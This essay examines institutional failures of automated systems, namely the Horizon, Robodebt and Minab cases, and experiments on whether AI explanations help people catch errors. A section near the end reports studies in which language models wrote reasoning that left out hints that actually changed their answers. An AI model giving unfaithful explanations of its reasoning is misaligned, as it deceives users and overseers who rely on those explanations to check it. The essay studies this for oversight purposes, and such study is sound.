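This software was opaque because of secrecy and contracts, not because it was too complex to understand. A programmer with the right records could trace a wrong balance back to a fault. Subpostmasters couldn't see Fujitsu's log of known errors or the full record of what had happened to their accounts. The Post Office could request that record, but its contract capped the number of requests it could make each year without paying extra. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. The software had no way to dispute a shortfall, and subpostmasters had to accept the figure before they could start the next accounting period. This left them worse off than officials who only have to justify an override.

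The Post Office received evidence of faults in Horizon early and repeatedly. Subpostmasters rang its helpline about problems, and many were told that nobody else had them. In 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 40 branches, and noted that news of it might affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, found that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" even though some employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors.

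The number of convictions should have raised doubts. Mayer Brown counts only 90 in the preceding 11 years, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. That is about eight a year, compared with more than 50 a year afterwards. Even a very accurate system can lead to many false accusations, so the Post Office could not safely assume that Horizon was catching thieves whom paper accounts had missed. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, making 144,000 balances a year. If the software gets 99.98% of them right and produces a false shortfall in one out of 5,000, there will be about 29 false shortfalls a year, more than three times the old number of convictions.

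English law made these accusations harder to answer. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, as Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* recounts. After its repeal took effect in 2000, while Horizon was still spreading to new branches, courts applied a common law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the change to the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. The Law Commission had recommended the repeal on the grounds that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes, but many of Horizon's errors were neither.

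The presumption can be rebutted. EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, explains that if someone shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the side relying on the evidence must prove that it was. In a theft trial, the prosecution would normally have to prove that money was missing. Under the presumption, Horizon's figure could count as that proof unless the subpostmaster could point to a fault. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults, and the Post Office was usually also the prosecutor. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for Horizon data before her trial in 2010 but did not get all of it, and the court sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

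The presumption was only partly to blame, because prosecutors also have a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. The court said the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in unreliable accounts as a certain loss. Two years earlier, the judge in *Bates v Post Office*, the civil case that established the faults, had compared the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's soundness to "maintaining that the earth is flat". Parliament quashed convictions en masse through an Act passed on 24 May 2024. The inquiry thought it possible that at least 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

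Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked lawyers and computer scientists for evidence between January and April 2025. The ministry wanted any change to cover only evidence generated by software, including AI, and exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. It also worried that cases would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. When the government changed in 2026, the ministry's page still listed the exercise as closed, with no outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force. If so, it presumably also covers a neural network's output.

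Critics agree more about the problem than the remedy. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption always rested on incorrect conclusions by the Law Commission. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, considers the presumption increasingly unfit for use. It also reports that Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has campaigned on the issue for years, wants experts to write and regularly update a code of practice for judges and lawyers. The judge from the *Bates* trial has warned that there is no simple replacement. In 2021 a group including Mason and the barrister Paul Marshall proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first have to disclose the system's known errors and how its owners manage them. That would have helped Horizon's victims more than requiring a certificate that the computer was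 working, because the Post Office would probably have signed one.

### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began automating its search for overpaid welfare benefits, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data usually gave only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. If that total didn't match what the person had reported, and the person didn't supply payslips or other details, the scheme spread the total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

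Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. He correctly reports that he earned nothing while claiming. Averaging spreads his earnings over all 26 fortnights, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 each time he claimed. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the scheme calculates his entitlement as A$50 a fortnight and bills him for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

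The flaw takes only basic arithmetic to see. The average is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people who claim benefits for part of a year seldom have them. The department's staff understood averaging, since they had used it before in a limited way, when officers also checked doubtful cases with employers. Under the new scheme, recipients had to do the checking themselves, and they might need payslips from several years earlier.

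Using averaged income to prove a debt was also unlawful, because the law required a calculation based on what people had actually earned in each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services pointed this out in 2014, before the scheme started, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 said that no new legislation was needed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

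The government received repeated warnings. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, few people heard of them. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department explaining how the scheme produced false debts. According to the commission, officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the legal doubts during its investigation that year. In 2018 a law firm also concluded in draft advice that the scheme was unlawful, but officials never had the advice finalised. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

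Officials discounted these objections because the scheme had promised savings of more than A$1 billion and suited ministers who wanted to look tough on welfare fraud. Admitting that the scheme was unlawful would have meant giving up the savings and refunding the debts. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had wrongly raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of that. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

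This failure is hard to blame on opacity, because the officials who kept the scheme running already knew how it worked. Some also knew of legal advice against it, so they may not have trusted it much either. The government was confident in the sense that its budget and procedures treated the debts as real. The scheme was, however, opaque to many recipients, whose letters did not explain the averaging, and this made the debts harder to contest. The commission recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them.

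### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other counts differ somewhat. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to satellite analysis by Amnesty International, cited by Air Force Times, the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

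American forces planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them, and it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, scanned and summarised documents for Maven. None of this establishes that Maven picked the school.

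Press reports, which rely largely on unnamed officials, conflict on that point. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compile target lists for possible wars. They think the compound was probably on a list that American officials had built over decades, and that reviewers missed changes in the satellite images that AI might have caught. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts could be right if Maven recommended a target that people had put on the list years earlier.

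The stale intelligence is less disputed. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on *Los Angeles Times* reporting. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

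Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review adds more causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account in a partisan newsletter. The Pentagon had cut the team responsible for reducing civilian harm at Central Command, which ran the campaign, from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Some personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag inconsistent or outdated intelligence, but it didn't in this case. Erfan's headline goes further than this evidence, since overreliance on AI is only one of several causes in the reported findings.

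CNN's sources say that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts about old intelligence, whereas Bloomberg's say that Maven failed to flag the problem. Perhaps the alerts gave only the age of a file, not that the building had become a school. If staff did take the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound, they made an omission error like those of the students in Skitka's study, who missed events when their automated aid gave no alert. A sentence in the manual saying that Maven did not check for outdated intelligence would have been enough to prevent this error, even if staff did not understand Maven's algorithms.

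Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines intelligence for errors that people have missed. This suggests that Palantir saw a gap, but doesn't show that the earlier version malfunctioned. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

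The Pentagon has published very little. In March an American official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026), but by June the government had publicly said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. Lawmakers said that investigators had submitted a first version of their report in April and that Central Command had held on to it (Egypt Independent, 2026). In October *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a plan to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the findings were still unreleased.

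Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident and concluded that American forces had aimed at the school. That fits the reports of a wrong entry in the target database, since planners could have aimed at the school believing it was still a military building.

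Maven may have contributed most through speed. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, although planners had prepared many of them in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that staff have very little time to check that each target is legitimate. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Such checks may be difficult. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an inquiry into another airstrike, quotes a military spokesperson as saying there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in particular strikes. A military that doesn't record when it uses AI can't tell whether AI makes its strikes more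 or less accurate.

### Which failures needed an opaque model

| Case | Who could see how the system worked | Evidence inside the institution | Would a readable system have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | The model's developers, but not reviewing officials or parents | A staff lawyer's advice and the Ombudsman's report, 2017 | Some of the discrimination, perhaps, but not the ruinous debts |
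| Horizon | Fujitsu and, in part, the Post Office | Complaints, known bugs and a barrister's warning, 2013 | Only if subpostmasters and courts had also seen the error records |
| Robodebt | Any official who asked | Legal advice from 2014 and tribunal rulings from 2017 | No, because it was already readable |
| Minab | Unclear | An analyst's note from 2019 and, reportedly, alerts about old intelligence | Unknown, but the reported errors did not require an opaque model |

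None of the four failures clearly required a model too complex to understand. The Dutch case comes closest, because officials checked families based on unexplained scores. But a written list of risk factors could have produced the same discrimination, and the repayment rule would have bankrupted people however officials had selected them. The Horizon failure did depend on opacity, but a court order could end it, and the Post Office's faults came to light when judges made it hand over documents. At Minab, the reported errors could have happened with a paper target list, although AI may have made them more likely by speeding up the work and leading staff to think someone was checking when nobody was.

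The Dutch, British and Australian institutions all treated objections as a threat. Each carried on after a clear warning from a lawyer. Hindsight can make this judgment unfair, since large organisations receive many unfounded complaints and inquiries can always find a memo that somebody should have read. But these institutions could have checked the complaints with little effort. The Post Office could have examined the full records behind a few dozen disputed shortfalls, and the Australian government could have compared a few hundred averaged debts with payslips. The Minab case is less clear. The analyst's note seems to have got lost between databases, which can happen without any hostility to objections. But CNN's sources allege that repeated warnings were ignored for the sake of speed, and if so, that would be the same kind of failure as in the other three cases.

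Opacity may have had more effect on how long the failures lasted. Robodebt's critics could demonstrate its error by hand from a few payslips, and were doing so publicly within months of its full launch in 2016. The government stopped averaging income about three years later. Subpostmasters couldn't demonstrate Horizon's errors themselves because the proof was in Fujitsu's records, and nearly 20 years passed between the system's introduction and the judgment that exposed its faults. Differences between the two countries' courts and politics may partly explain why Horizon's failure lasted longer. But an institution that doesn't want to hear objections can resist them much longer when the people it has wronged can't see the evidence.

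## What explanations do to reliance

An obvious remedy for opacity is to have the software give reasons. The benefits office could ask its vendor to add a line under each fraud score listing what raised it. The usual argument for doing this has three steps:

1. The explanation shows what the recommendation was based on.
2. The user notices when that basis is bad.
3. The user then rejects the bad recommendation and goes on accepting good ones.

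The argument held in Chan's loan experiment, where some people changed their decisions when they saw that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk. But people can object to race as a reason without knowing anything about lending. A caseworker who reads "high score: recent change of address" has to work out whether moving house is a sign of fraud, and whether it is one for this claimant. She may also find the score more convincing just because it comes with a reason.

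### Four kinds of explanation

Feature weights divide a score among the facts that went into it. For one claim, the software might start from the average score of 40, add 30 points for three changes of address and 18 for a second employer, and subtract 5 for a long work history, giving 83. SHAP, the method Chan used, produces this kind of breakdown by measuring how a model's output shifts as its inputs change. The caseworker learns which facts raised or lowered the score and by how much, but not why those facts should affect it.

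For images, the usual explanation is a heat map that highlights the areas that most influenced the result. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, 17 of which used image-based explanations. The most common technique was Grad-CAM, a type of heat map. A heat map doesn't show what the program found in the highlighted area. If the bright patch covers the mole, a doctor can rule out that the program was responding to a ruler at the edge of the photograph, but she still has to decide whether the mole is cancerous.

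Other systems retrieve similar past cases, which are easy to understand but can be one-sided. In an experiment reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the retrieved images always had the same label as the program's prediction. If the program wrongly classified a mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the user would see only pictures of melanomas.

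*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 93% of general users found narrative explanations built from SHAP weights more convincing than the weights alone. The narratives also tended to improve users' understanding of the model's reasoning, but did not affect whether users agreed with it.

### Early experiments

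Understanding a model doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants could see the model's formula, and others saw only its estimate. People who saw a simple formula could better predict the model's output, but they followed its estimates no more sensibly than the others did. When the model badly overpriced an odd apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct the error. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted these participants from how strange the apartment was.

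In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how people use AI advice on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a product review was positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. The advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

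Explanations also did little to protect clinicians from biased AI predictions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model that, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone, and by 9.1 points when shown with heat maps that were supposed to reveal that the model was relying on the wrong things. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

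In a small pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) told lenders what each choice would probably earn them. People then relied more on the AI, especially when it was wrong. This is not very surprising, because a forecast profit is another output of the same model and gives the lender nothing independent to check.

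*AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, uses the term "white-box paradox" for cases in which explanations do nothing or make decisions worse. Marusich and colleagues cite an exception, a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival in which explanations improved decisions. But they also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often provide no benefit beyond that of the AI's prediction alone.

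### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues responded to these discouraging findings in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation should help only if it makes checking easier than doing the task from scratch. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Finding the way out of a large maze is slow, but a line drawn from the entrance to the proposed exit is quick to check, because the participant only has to see whether it crosses a wall. Such explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard but made little difference when it was easy, since people could then solve it themselves.

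Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues more generally that an explanation improves on the AI's advice only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Most explanations don't let the user do this. Knowing that three changes of address added 30 points does not tell the caseworker whether the claim is fraudulent, so she has as much work to do as before.

A simple calculation shows why the type of explanation matters. Suppose the caseworker believes that the software is wrong on a share *p* of claims. Letting an error through will cost her *L* minutes of trouble later, and checking takes *c* minutes. If she cares only about her time, and checking always exposes an error, she should check when

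*p* × *L* > *c*.

If *p* is 10% and *L* is 60 minutes, a check is worth up to six minutes. She won't read the whole file if that takes 20 minutes. But if the explanation is "tenancy agreement unsigned", she will check, because she can open the agreement in two minutes.

But an explanation can also change her estimate of *p*. If a confident paragraph persuades her that only 2% of such recommendations are wrong, a check is worth 1.2 minutes, and she no longer opens the agreement. The same explanation can therefore make checking easier and make it seem less necessary. Which effect is larger depends on the explanation and the reader, which may be why the experiments had different results.

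### Reasons in prose

Language models have made persuasive paragraphs easy to produce. Marusich and colleagues tested their effect on 320 people recruited online, who judged whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. Some participants saw no explanation of the prediction. The others saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive one, which appeared word by word to encourage them to read it.

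The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them overblown. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy did not improve because explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. Without explanations, participants were fairly good at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones.

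This was a hard test for narratives because the table contained all the evidence. A narrative could point to a student's absences, but the participant had nothing further to look up, so it is unclear whether people would have done better if the explanation had directed them to a document.

In a field experiment, MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social entrepreneurs, had 228 people screen 48 real proposals on health equity. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analyses the resulting 3,002 decisions. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and with the same recommendation plus a written rationale.

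Versions of the paper differ on whether recommendations with rationales led to better decisions than unaided judgement. In the 2025 version, recommendations improved decisions with or without rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the latest version found an improvement only for recommendations without rationales. The latest result should take precedence, but in both the 2025 and 2026 versions, adding a rationale did not improve on a recommendation alone.

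The rationales did the most damage when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Wright reports that screeners were especially likely to comply in those cases, and turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the consultancy Okoone, says that screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's 54% of the time without AI and roughly 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without a rationale. If so, the recommendation had most of the influence, and the rationale mainly changed which recommendations people followed. The expert panel's opinion is an uncertain standard, since nobody yet knows which proposals will succeed.

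An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, has a result that fits the argument about how easily people can check a recommendation. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a factual criterion, seeing a rationale did not change how often screeners agreed. When the criterion was a matter of opinion, screeners agreed 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. Screeners can check a factual claim against the proposal, but a well-written opinion about whether an idea is promising is hard to refute. The effect was similar for the 72 experts and the 156 other screeners.

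That version also reported that screeners who clicked more while considering a rejection on factual grounds were more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale. They may have disagreed first and then looked for evidence, so this doesn't show that reading closely led them to disagree.

*The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the 2024 version of the experiment, described the rationales as "particularly effective" and noted that screeners followed them more. Two years later, researchers presented much the same behaviour as a danger. An organisation that judges an explanation feature by how often staff accept the advice could easily make the same mistake as the summary.

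### Two opposing effects

Explanations may help people spot errors and also make them trust the system too much. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. All received AI advice, and about half also saw SHAP explanations. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers tampered with some of its inputs to produce errors that participants had a fair chance of noticing.

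After 12 cars, participants rated the AI's transparency, competence, and responsibility for the outcome. People who saw explanations rated it as more transparent. Higher transparency ratings were associated with fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But they were also associated with trusting the AI's competence more and holding it more responsible, both of which were linked to more such switches. The researchers found no comparable pattern for switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

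This kind of study is called a mediation analysis because it divides the effect of an explanation among the beliefs through which it may act. The result is plausible but weaker than it looks. The experimenters randomly assigned the explanations, so they can be confident that explanations raised the transparency ratings, but they did not randomly assign trust or responsibility. A person who had followed the AI on most of the cars might call it competent afterwards to justify having done so, so reliance would have caused the trust. People who are generally trusting might also rate the AI highly and follow its advice more readily, whatever they see on the screen.

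A better test would change trust separately, for example by giving some participants a more impressive account of the AI's record. Until then, the study offers a reasonable but unconfirmed reason why explanations so often have no overall effect.

### What expertise changes

The clearest evidence that the reader matters comes from the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first part, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, both with and without AI. The AI was right on ten of the 12 images each person saw, and everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some participants also saw a heat map, similar images or a narrative written by a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

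| Type of help | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Narrative | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), drawing on the published paper, reports the same gains and losses for narratives and the same 14.6-point loss for the prediction alone.

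Each kind of explanation increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice, and narratives increased both the most. People given narratives also had the largest overall gain, because the AI was usually right. Compared with a bare prediction, a narrative raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, narratives would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. As in the benefits office, average accuracy can rise while people get worse at catching errors. Average accuracy also counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm, which few patients would accept. The overall differences between types of help were not statistically significant, but the extra harm from wrong advice with a narrative was (p = 0.035).

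The narratives were persuasive even when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, and lay people were more willing to follow correct advice with a low-quality narrative than with a low-quality heat map or set of images. This is evidence against the idea that users will notice when a recommendation has a weak basis. The narratives rarely invented features and more often cited real but ambiguous ones. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, and the narrative cited the mole's mismatched halves. A lay person could see that the halves did not match and become more confident in the wrong answer.

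In the second part of the experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases and typed in their answers. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Orson Xu, who led the study, explains the contrast in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, but for other people "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

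The physicians' resistance to wrong advice may be less impressive than it sounds. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. This could happen far more often to the lay people, who started at 69.7% on an easier task. To address this difference, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that a larger share of them were "deferential", defined as getting every case wrong that the AI got wrong. A student who ignored the AI but made different mistakes on those cases would also count as deferential, so the measure partly reflects knowledge of skin disease. The physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's narrative before making their own diagnosis.

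Physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with a prediction alone and by 17.7 with a narrative explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). With narratives, however, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI, which could help them decide when to refer a patient to a specialist.

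Specialists may gain more from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy with explanations and 79.9% with predictions alone, weighting melanomas and harmless moles equally. The gain was statistically significant but uneven: 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. It is not possible to tell from accuracy alone whether they accepted more right advice, rejected more wrong advice, or both.

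The format of an explanation may matter for specialists too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment in which 101 American radiologists assessed 20 difficult cases, each with a short history and a scan. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief case for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

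Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists identify and correct errors. But GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave steps and 75% when it gave a short answer, so the radiologists who saw steps also had better advice. The steps still showed a benefit in one analysis that adjusted for this, but there was no significant benefit in another that used only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

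The rates at which radiologists followed wrong advice also count against the researchers' interpretation. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its reasons were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% with a short answer, so the steps did not help them catch these errors. With the list of five, the rate was 80.0%, perhaps because a long list seems complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth possibility.

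Radiologists agreed with the software's correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when its step-by-step reasons were faulty, compared with 90.8% when the reasons were sound. Agreeing despite faulty reasons may have been sensible, since an expert who can see the right diagnosis on the scan does not need good reasons from the software. But it also suggests that the radiologists were checking the diagnosis against the scan and paying less attention to the reasons.

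### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The argument for explanations also assumes that they are faithful to how the system reached its output. An explanation can be true without being faithful. Suppose the fraud software gives a claim a high score mainly because of the claimant's postcode, and a language model then explains the score by writing that her March bank statement shows an undeclared payment. If the payment is there, the explanation is true, but it leaves out the main reason for the score.

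The caseworker may not need a faithful explanation to decide today's claim. She can open the bank statement, find the payment and ask the claimant about it, much as the lung radiologists went back to the scan. But if she wants to know whether the software discriminates against certain neighbourhoods, an unfaithful explanation is worse than none, because it could leave out postcode even if the software relies on it.

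Heat maps can be unfaithful too. According to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, some shift substantially after tiny changes to the image, and Grad-CAM may highlight a broad region instead of the structure that mattered. SHAP weights are closer to a measurement of the model's behaviour, but Matschak and colleagues warn that they are approximations and can mislead.

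Narratives have a weaker connection to the calculation, and some experiments made faithfulness very unlikely. In the dermatology study, one program made the diagnosis and GPT-4 wrote a justification without access to that program's reasoning, so the two could have matched only by chance. Marusich and colleagues used a single model but told it to give its prediction before its explanation. Language models write text in order, so the written explanation cannot have helped to produce the prediction, although the model may have used similar considerations internally.

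Having the model write out its reasoning first doesn't solve the problem. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on the next question, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasoning for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models, trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than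 reasoning that mentioned it.

Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. Planting hints in exam questions is also an artificial test, and a model that doesn't mention a hint may be faithful about everything else. The evidence from ordinary recommendations is weaker. Silva (2025) found in a dissertation that the reasons language models gave for their recommendations to users often failed tests of faithfulness.

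A fluent but unfaithful reason is hard to detect because every fact in it can be correct. A benefits file contains dozens of facts, and a competent writer could use some to argue for paying the claim and others to argue for investigating it. A caseworker who checks the facts confirms that the narrative is accurate about the claimant, which makes it more convincing, but learns nothing about the score. The narrative won't contain an obvious contradiction either, because language models are good at writing coherent text.

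Changing the input and checking the output tests whether an explanation is faithful. The vendor could resubmit the claim once with a different postcode and once with the undeclared payment removed. If the score falls from 83 to 45 in the first test and stays at 83 in the second, the reason in the narrative was wrong. A caseworker with four minutes per file doesn't have time to run these tests, and her screen probably doesn't allow them.

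Developers can also limit what a narrative includes. Marusich and colleagues describe Explingo, a system in which one language model turns SHAP weights into prose and a second grades the result for accuracy and completeness. At best, the text is as faithful to the model as the weights are. The caseworker would learn from it that three changes of address raised the score, but she would still have to find out why the claimant had moved.

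### Who benefits

People who know little about the task benefit most from narratives when the AI is right and are harmed most by them when it is wrong. An organisation might accept that trade-off if errors are rare and minor, but it should admit that it is relying on the software and not on its staff's ability to correct it. If a single error can make someone lose their home, a recommendation alone seems safer than one with a persuasive paragraph, though the evidence comes mostly from people with no stake in the outcome.

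Expertise helps only if it gives people something to check the advice against. Physicians know what skin diseases look like, and radiologists can go back to the scan. MIT Solve's experts knew the competition well but had no reliable way to tell which early ideas would succeed, and the rationales swayed them about as much as they swayed anyone else. Caseworkers are probably somewhere in between. They can easily spot a false claim about a payslip, but may be no better than the public at judging whether a pattern of addresses suggests fraud.

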